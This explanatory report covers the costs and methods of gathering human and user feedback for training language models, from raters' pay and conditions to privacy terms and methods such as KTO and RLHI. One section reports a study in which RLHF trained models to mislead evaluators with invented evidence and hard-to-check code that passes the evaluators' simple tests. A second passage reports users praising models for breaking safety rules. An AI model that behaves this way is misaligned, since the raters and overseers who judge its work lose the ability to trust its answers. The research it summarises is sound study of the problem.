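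Between April and July 2025, CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Most (85%) had to be on call when no tasks were available, and 26% waited at their computers for more than eight hours a week. Only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages about $11.75 an hour.

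About a quarter of respondents also received no pay for training, and 53% received none for qualification tests. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. One worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said the company gives few reasons for suspensions because it doesn't want to help scammers, but objected that honest workers lose their income without learning why.

CWA recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The sample also included content moderators and people who rate search results, so $15 isn't a reliable estimate of what raters of chatbot answers earn. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented the results as evidence that poor conditions known in the Global South are also widespread in the United States. The evidence from the two regions is similar on unpaid time, at least. AlgorithmWatch's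 *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platforms and received no pay for about 34% of that time.

Even a large project can end with little warning. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors that a project called Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), which cites Business Insider. Mercor soon offered them places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises the same reporting, says Musen was for Meta and had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Several contractors said they had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. A Mercor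 spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details were wrong. The company has said that its work is contracted by project and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change.

These conditions affect the labels as well as the workers. Among CWA's respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker who checked facts for Google projects had five minutes for each task and said, "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge." Another said they were paid for five minutes to review a video that could last three hours. Such limits reduce the time per item in the cost formula, but they may also reduce the share of usable labels. The developer may not notice if raters guess, because a guess can look like any other label.

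Poor instructions also waste work. Only 14% of CWA's respondents said that their employer had made its performance standards completely clear, and 83% said that at least once a month they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A developer could test this guess cheaply by giving two groups the same small batch of tasks with different instructions.

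### Calendar time

More raters can finish a batch sooner. If each specialist works 10 hours a week, 500 of them would finish the hypothetical 75,000-hour specialist batch in 15 weeks, and 1,000 would finish it in seven and a half. Some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, so the number of contractors a vendor has is a poor guide to how quickly it can deliver.

Hiring more people doesn't speed up every step, because engineers have to train a model on one batch of labels to find out what the next batch should contain. McAleese and colleagues collected data for several months, over many iterations of their models, and twice updated the model that contractors were trying to fool. If they had paid to collect all the data at once, all of it would have been for the first version.

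This stop-and-start demand helps explain the workers' complaints about waiting and cancellation. A developer wants a large trained team the day a new batch is ready, but has no use for it while engineers are studying the last one. Paying people to wait would make the team more dependable, but the developer or the vendor would then bear a cost that now falls largely on the raters.

### Scarce expertise

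Higher pay can attract specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes better-paid labellers as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Part of the labour supply therefore depends on a weak job market, and developers might have to pay more if these people had better options.

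Raters with general experience may still lack the knowledge a particular question requires. The contractors used by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, yet some were missing knowledge they needed, for example about a specific software library. Finding someone who knows that library is harder than finding a programmer, and the developer may need that person for only a few of the 50,000 comparisons.

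Vendors can also waste the expertise they have. A CWA respondent with a PhD said that a vendor had sought experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. CWA also reports that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This lets the same workforce rate more answers, but a rater who understands only part of a medical answer can miss the sentence that makes it dangerous.

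### Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

Even skilled raters can fail if a model learns to make mistakes they don't catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages. Both had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the raters as well as the model.

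For the questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose one of two answers and argue for it. They did this twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they trained a model of the same size to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. The real standard was an average of 34 tests per problem.

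The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from each task. They had up to 3 minutes for a passage question and 10 minutes for a program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
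|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They hadn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before.

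The trained models had learned to make their mistakes harder to see. When answering questions, they invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Their faulty programs were harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its error was easy to find.

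When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the imperfect reward rather than the training method. They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing.

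How far this applies to a real labelling programme depends partly on the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators with three minutes could only skim them and had to rely on the model's argument. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so the questions were not beyond human judgement. The study is therefore stronger evidence about hurried raters than about the limits of human judgement, although many real raters are also in a hurry.

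Giving raters more time while collecting the training data may not be enough. The people who judged the arguments behind the first reward model had no time limit, yet that model led to the largest rise in wrong judgements. A small reward model can learn the wrong criteria even from careful labels. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the final answers would have misled evaluators with unlimited time. Their models were small and are now obsolete, and they didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

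### Help from AI critics

One response is to give raters a model that looks for mistakes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built such a critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

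Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did, even though the people came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, could run the code and typically spent 50 minutes on it. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialised knowledge.

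The critic often reported nonexistent bugs or trivial problems. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than the critic's own reviews. The edited reviews were no more thorough than the critic's, which suggests that the contractors helped mostly by deleting bad comments. They less often added points the critic had missed.

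The most relevant test for a labelling programme used answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Where the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% applies only to answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique can lead a rater to accept a fault that isn't there. Even so, the researchers had trained the critic only on code, and most of these answers were not code.

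This partly addresses the problem Wen and colleagues found. CriticGPT's other tests used bugs that contractors had inserted or that an earlier rater had already caught. A model trained on assisted raters' judgements might learn to make mistakes that both the rater and the critic overlook. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on assisted labels improves a model, because the experiment would have cost too much. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases but add consistent biases of its own. The programs they tested were also short, whereas AI agents now work across whole projects.

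### Which limits more money can relax

For comparisons that generalists can judge, money is the main limit, but not a severe one for a company that can spend $1 billion a year on data. At the full price of $9.38 each, a million usable comparisons would cost about $9.4 million. A million specialist comparisons at $422 each would cost $422 million, and a developer that wanted them quickly would probably have to raise its pay to find enough specialists. Higher pay can draw people from other work within weeks, but training a new specialist takes years. Spending more also shortens the labelling that raters can divide among themselves, but not the wait for training results between batches.

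How far money helps with hard judgements depends on why raters get them wrong. If they are rushed, the developer can buy more time. Giving raters fifteen minutes instead of three for each of Wen and colleagues' questions would cost five times as much, but might remove many of the errors. Buying more hurried reviews could make matters worse. Suppose each rater independently approves a wrong answer 41% of the time, as evaluators did before the model's training in the first row of the table. A majority of three would approve it 37% of the time. After training, the individual rate rose to 65%, which would raise the majority's rate to 72%. Once a model's mistakes convince most raters, a developer needs to change how people judge, for example by giving them a critic or paying experts to write down in advance what a correct answer must contain.

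## What users reveal and how to collect it

Unlike raters who judge answers to other people's prompts, end users know what they wanted, and they may later find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked. But few label an answer, so developers have to infer most of their judgements from what users do next.

### Signals and their other possible causes

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the developer infers satisfaction, such as keeping an edit. Researchers differ on how to classify comments typed into a chat. In this report, a complaint such as "that's wrong" counts as explicit because the user means it as a judgement.

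| Signal | Type | What it may measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | Satisfaction with one answer | Liking its tone, or being pleased that the model broke a rule |
| Side-by-side choice | Explicit | Which of two answers the user prefers | Length, position on the screen, or hurry to dismiss the question |
| Written correction | Explicit | What was wrong, and often how to fix it | A wish the user hadn't mentioned, or the user's own mistake |
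| Repeated or reworded request | Implicit | The answer missed the point | A badly worded first request |
| Regeneration (asking for another answer to the same request) | Implicit | Dissatisfaction | Curiosity, or wanting several options |
| Kept edit | Implicit | The work was good enough to use | The user hasn't checked it yet |
| Continued chat | Implicit | Interest | Repeated failure, or a long task |
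| Gaze and mouse movement | Implicit | Attention to an answer | Page layout, confusion, or the need to scroll |

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer. To train on it, the developer needs either a second answer to the same prompt or a method that works with ratings of single answers. Side-by-side choices produce preference pairs directly. ChatGPT sometimes interrupts users to ask which of two answers they prefer. Image generators such as Midjourney show several images for each request, and Lambert points out that these companies train on which one the user picks. Users have a reason to choose carefully because they want to use the image. Lambert also reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers with almost the same content. A forced choice between such similar answers is close to random, which is one reason to offer a "tie" button.

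A suggested edit that the user keeps can be stronger evidence of quality than a click, because the user has to work with the result. The code editor Cursor trains on signals of this kind. A programmer may accept a suggestion in a second and delete it an hour later, so checking immediately overstates quality. But if the model's developer waits a week to check, it may already have replaced the model that the label describes.

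### What people write to chatbots

Chat logs contain far more criticism than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
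| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Attempts with feedback outnumbered praise by 21 to 1 and made up 83.15% of users' messages after the fifth turn. Continued chat is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction on its own, since most people who kept going were still trying to improve an earlier answer. Some of them may have been happy, though, because the category includes refinements. It covers a novelist polishing a scene through ten drafts as well as someone who can't get a spreadsheet formula to work. New requests are ambiguous too, because people change the subject both when they have what they need and when they have given up.

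If 27.07% of messages were first requests, the conversations averaged about 3.7 user messages. Jin and colleagues report an average of 2.54 turns for WildChat conversations, so the percentages probably exclude conversations that ended after one answer. Users who left then may have been satisfied or dissatisfied, and it's impossible to tell which from the text of their chats.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied a different collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations with 25 models. One of them read 300 conversations and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all:

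- 37 repeated or reworded the request.
- 24 asked for clarification.
- 18 pointed out an error and explained how to correct it.
- 13 only pointed out an error.
- 9 praised the answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because correcting a model helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. They also found feedback more often than an earlier study of a 2019 chatbot did. That study reported only 11 instances in 100 conversations, even though the chatbot made 48 errors. People may give more feedback when they expect the model to understand them.

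Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on how feedback is defined. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled follow-up messages in 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. Jin and colleagues classified only about 45% of follow-up messages as repeated attempts or praise. The hand-labelled sample was small, and many messages are open to interpretation. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a chart could be a criticism of the chart or the next step in making it.

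Software has the same difficulty. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an automatic detector on their hand-labelled conversations, 58 of its 134 detections were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real instances. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, when one user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, the detector classed this as a request for clarification and the annotator classed it as a new question. The detector found 173,859 examples in the full collection, of which about 75,000 would be correct at the same precision. It used a model that is now old, and a newer one should do better on the clear cases.

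### What a correction is worth

Written corrections can tell a model something it wouldn't have worked out for itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by inserting errors into good answers and asking models to improve the answers, with or without feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 42.7% to 77.9%.

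With real complaints from chat logs, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These results are less certain because another model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the inserted errors). When the same model compared Gemini's revisions side by side, it preferred the one made with feedback in just 34% of the real cases where only that revision had solved the problem. A developer that checks user feedback against a model's preferences may therefore throw away some of the corrections it most needs.

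A user's complaint may be valid but not apply to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the model should remember that for this user, but it shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which complaints should apply to anyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. Users also differ in the style they prefer. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 49.9% preferred expansive answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones.

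A developer that rewards every praised answer would also reward some that break the model's safety rules. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of the examples they read showed users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests. Many of these users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it.

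### Who clicks

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, the totals can be badly misleading.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click, the developer receives 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Apparent approval is 9 out of 19, or 47%, although true satisfaction is 90%. In general, if s is the share of satisfied users, a is their click rate and b is the click rate of dissatisfied users,

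apparent approval = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

A developer that knows the two click rates can correct for the bias by multiplying the apparent odds of approval, 9 to 10, by b/a, which is 10. This gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90% approval. The developer could estimate the rates by questioning a random sample of users, though people who ignore the question may differ from those who answer it.

If the click rates stay constant, the bias doesn't change which of two models looks better, because the one that satisfies more people still gets the higher approval. It can change the ranking when click rates depend on the kind of answer. Suppose jokes and tax advice each satisfy 90% of users, and 10% of dissatisfied users click either way. If 3% of the people who like a joke click, but only 1% of the people who like the tax advice do, then 73% of the clicks on jokes are approving, compared with 47% of those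 on tax advice. A model trained on these clicks could learn to joke more, even though users were equally satisfied with both.

### How many weak labels equal a good one

Users' labels can also be wrong at random, for example because of a misplaced click. Collecting more of them helps, but the number required rises steeply as accuracy falls. Let p be the probability that a label is right. If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is worth 2p − 1. The random error in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of labels needed grows as

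1 / (2p − 1)².

This comes to 4 when labels are right 75% of the time and 100 when they are right 55% of the time. The developer therefore needs about 25 times as many of the weaker labels. The formula ignores that the better labels also vary less, and allowing for this raises the ratio to 33.

A developer who wants to replace 50,000 rater labels that are right 75% of the time with clicks that are right 55% of the time needs about 1.25 million clicks. If users click on 1% of answers, the product has to serve 125 million answers. That would take 30 hours for a product that serves 100 million answers a day, and 34 years for one that serves 10,000.

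As with raters, collecting more labels does not remove a bias that users share. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, more clicks will make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse and eye movements can be recorded even when nobody clicks a button. Chang and colleagues paid 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to chat with models about topics of their choice. With the workers' consent, software recorded their mouse position about ten times a second and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 tasks, workers saw two models' answers side by side and marked the one they preferred.

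Reward models that used only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53%, barely better than guessing. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 64% when it also used mouse and eye movements. By the formula above, a label with 64% accuracy is worth almost eight labels with 55% accuracy. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, since accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data but only to 63% without the gaze data.

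Workers tended to read further and spend longer on answers they liked, but they also read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. The mouse followed their gaze closely only on longer answers, where they had to scroll. Some of the measurements covered the time when workers were marking their preferences, which ordinary users don't do, so part of the gain in accuracy might disappear in a real product. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, while ordinary users can skim.

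The better predictions led to better models in a small test. Chang and colleagues used DPO to train eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and another model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 points with predictions based on text alone and 0.35 with predictions that also used mouse movements. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the eye-tracking data was noisy. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised scores by only 0.11, but the comparison was uneven because the predictions included a confidence level that the training could use and the workers' choices didn't.

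### Which behaviour to reward

Even accurate signals can favour different behaviour. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot chose among six ways of speaking, combining three speeds with concise or detailed answers. The researchers used three definitions of success in turn: a rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation with at least two exchanges.

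The robot used Thompson sampling to learn which ways of speaking worked. For each one, it kept a probability distribution, Beta(α, β), over the success rate, adding 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. Before each encounter, it drew a random success rate from each distribution and used the way of speaking with the highest draw, so it tended to use promising options more often while still trying uncertain ones.

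| Way of speaking | High rating | Thanks or goodbye | At least two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% | 33.3% | 59.6% |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% | 0% | 59.8% |

The robot got its best ratings when it spoke at normal speed. Fast, detailed speech kept people talking about as well as any other style, but none of those conversations ended with a goodbye. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prolong a conversation and make it harder to end cleanly, while fast answers may be more entertaining. A developer who rewarded longer conversations would therefore have chosen a different robot from a developer who rewarded satisfaction.

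The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Fast, detailed speech had only 8 trials under the goodbye reward. Song and colleagues also tested the three rewards on different floors or at different times, so the shoppers may have differed. They ran another set of trials, mostly on holidays, in which the robot used all six ways of speaking roughly equally often. In those trials, the two fast options did best on all three measures, and 47.3% of the fast, detailed conversations ended with a goodbye. The researchers considered the holiday crowd too different for a fair comparison with the learned behaviour, but such a large change suggests that the audience can matter as much as the choice of reward.

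### What replaces the wage bill

User feedback saves raters' wages but has other costs, the largest of which is building a product that enough people want to use. A new company can buy 50,000 comparisons from a vendor within weeks, but it would need a widely used product to generate 125 million answers for real users.

The developer also has to build instrumentation, which is software that records what each user saw and did. A thumbs-down is of little use unless the log shows which model version wrote the answer, what came earlier in the conversation and whether the page loaded properly. For side-by-side choices, the log must include both answers and their positions on the screen. Generating the second answer also roughly doubles the computation for that request. To learn from written complaints, the developer has to run another model over the logs to find them, then have people check a sample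 of its findings.

Some questions require experiments on customers. In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results, so that differences between the users aren't mistaken for differences between the models. But some customers get the worse version. Suppose a product answers 90% of requests satisfactorily, and the developer sends 5% of a million requests to an experimental version that answers only 85% satisfactorily. The experiment produces 2,500 extra unsatisfactory answers. Asking users for their opinions can also bother them. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied.

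### What users have agreed to

Users, unlike paid raters, may not know they are producing training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Taking into account a change Anthropic announced that August, they concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the written policies didn't address the question. OpenAI described its practices across at least six documents. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in their training data.

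The terms still vary in 2026. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless the user opts out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows training on chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), updated in March 2026, says the company may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features. King and colleagues had found no clear way to opt out of training at Meta. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) reports that Facebook's December 2025 policy also covers the feedback people give its AI and allows the company to use information from these interactions to personalise advertising.

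Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if the consumer had explicitly agreed. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to choose whether to allow training by 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the new terms permit training unless the user turns it off. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, consumers could still control this setting in July 2026.

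Clicking a feedback button can override a user's privacy settings. If someone who has opted out of training at OpenAI clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When someone with Keep Activity off submits feedback to Google, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and may keep reviewed feedback and conversations for up to three years. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about a medical test may not expect to share the rest of the conversation.

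These rules also affect which users the data represents. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover its business products. A developer may therefore have plenty of feedback on homework and holiday plans but little on the work that companies pay most for. If users opt out of training at OpenAI, it can train only on new conversations in which they gave feedback, so the self-selection among them is even stronger.

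### European data-protection rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. The usual ones are a contract with the user, the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interests". If the company relies on consent, it has to ask first, and the user can withdraw consent at any time. A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask, but the user's interests must not outweigh its own, and the user has a right to object.

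Google relies on its contract with the user when it answers questions, on legitimate interests when it uses chats to improve its models, and on consent when it uses audio and live recordings to improve its services. It tells users that they may be able to object to its use of their data under laws such as the GDPR. So ordinary chats in Europe can still be collected by default, and users who dislike this have to act. Meta says it doesn't train on public data from the accounts of people under 18 in the EU.

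Consent is harder when a chat concerns someone else. A user who asks how to support a friend with depression can agree to share their own words, but the friend hasn't agreed to anything. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because the details of a story can still identify a person. According to King and colleagues, contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

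Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation in future training, but deleting it doesn't undo training that has already happened. Opting out doesn't undo past training either.

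## Turning conversation logs into training data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for reasons to build cycle lanes in their town. The chatbot answers with general claims about health and traffic, and the user replies, "Add some numbers." The log contains a request, an answer and a complaint, but no preference pair or score. Developers have at least three ways to turn this log into training data.

| Route | What the developer trains on | What the model should learn |
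|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answer | The same request, with a new answer that contains numbers marked as better than the original | Include numbers the first time |
| User-conditioned reward | The user's other requests, with new answers scored for how well they suit someone who likes numbers | Give this user numbers on other subjects too |
| Single label | The request and the original answer, marked "bad" | Avoid answers like this one |

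The first route uses the complaint to produce the new answer but leaves it out of the training prompt. If the prompt included the complaint, the model would only practise adding numbers on request. Leaving it out teaches the model to add them unasked, which helps if most people want numbers but not if only this user does. The second route reduces this problem by putting a description of the user in the prompt.

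The single label is the simplest to produce, but it discards the reason for the complaint. In part of their experiment with inserted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong, which helped about a third as much as explaining how to fix the error. The model revised these answers without any training, so the comparison shows how much information the feedback contained, but not how much a model would learn by training on it.

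### Learning from single labels

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, so it can't use labels on single answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can, called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Let r be log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to give answer y. Let z be the average of this quantity over the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence and serves as the reference point. The loss for one example is

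- w₊ × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) if the answer is good
- w₋ × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) if the answer is bad

where w₊ and w₋ are weights that the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1, z is 0 and both weights are 1. Before training, r is 0 and the loss for the answer without numbers is 0.5. If training makes that answer about 22,000 times less likely, r falls to −10 and the loss to 0.27.

The reference point, z, discourages general drift from the starting model. If the policy makes a good answer more likely only through such drift, z rises along with r and the loss hardly improves. Calculating z exactly would require sampling many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt.

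KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. When β(r − z) is −5 for an answer marked good, the loss changes about 1/38 as fast as it does at 0. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO is therefore less likely to learn from a misclick, but it may also ignore a correct label that is hard to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that the good ones together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. In WildChat, where critical follow-ups outnumber praise by 21 to 1, each praised answer would need 21 to 32 times the weight of a criticised one. Some users praise the model for breaking its safety rules, and those examples would get the same extra weight.

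In tests, KTO tolerated a severe imbalance between good and bad examples. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. But they made their labels by splitting existing preference pairs, which are a much cleaner source than chat logs.

Another problem with click logs is that most satisfied users do nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an action such as copying an answer as depending on both whether the user liked it and whether they bothered to act. Suppose users like 90% of answers and copy 5% of the ones they like. If a developer marked every uncopied answer as bad, about 90% of the answers marked bad would be ones that users liked.

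### Early rewriting at Microsoft

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the first route on a large scale, with GPT-4 searching 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision. GPT-4 found 8,186 messages expressing satisfaction and 27,711 expressing dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction) was almost as high as the annotators' agreement with one another.

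GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. A model wrote a new answer using this summary as an instruction, with a reminder to keep it safe. This produced a dataset of 20,281 preference pairs.

Without seeing the summary, GPT-4 tended to prefer the old answers to the new ones. With the summary as a checklist, it preferred the new answer more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. Shi and colleagues report that training on the dataset made three small models, all now obsolete, better at satisfying users' preferences. One of their tests also gave the judge GPT-4's summaries, so it partly measured how well the models satisfied GPT-4's interpretation of those preferences.

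### Meta's experiment with two routes

Jin and colleagues at Meta tested the first and second routes under the name Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. A language model summarised each user's history in a short description, or persona, which might say that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence.

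In the first variant, *user-guided rewrites*, Llama revised an answer in response to the user's complaint. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the revision, with the persona included in the prompt. They kept a pair of answers only if a reward model that had seen the persona scored the revision at least as high as the original and the pair also passed a general quality filter.

The second variant, *user-based rewards*, also works for requests that received no complaint. Llama generated 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scored them, taking the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. A complaint about cycle lanes could therefore affect how the model answers the same user's question about heating bills.

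The researchers didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies to fit around them. As a result, a complaint could follow an answer it didn't apply to. For example, a user who asked ChatGPT for numbers might now appear to be asking for them after an answer that already had plenty. The filters may have removed some of these mismatches.

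The main test used 100 users with long histories. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and then compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often it preferred the new answers.

| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
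| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Adding a persona to the test prompts raised the overall score of user-guided rewrites to 54.9%. Without personas, the gain was 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those came from rewriting answers from scratch, and seeing the complaint added the other 5.7.

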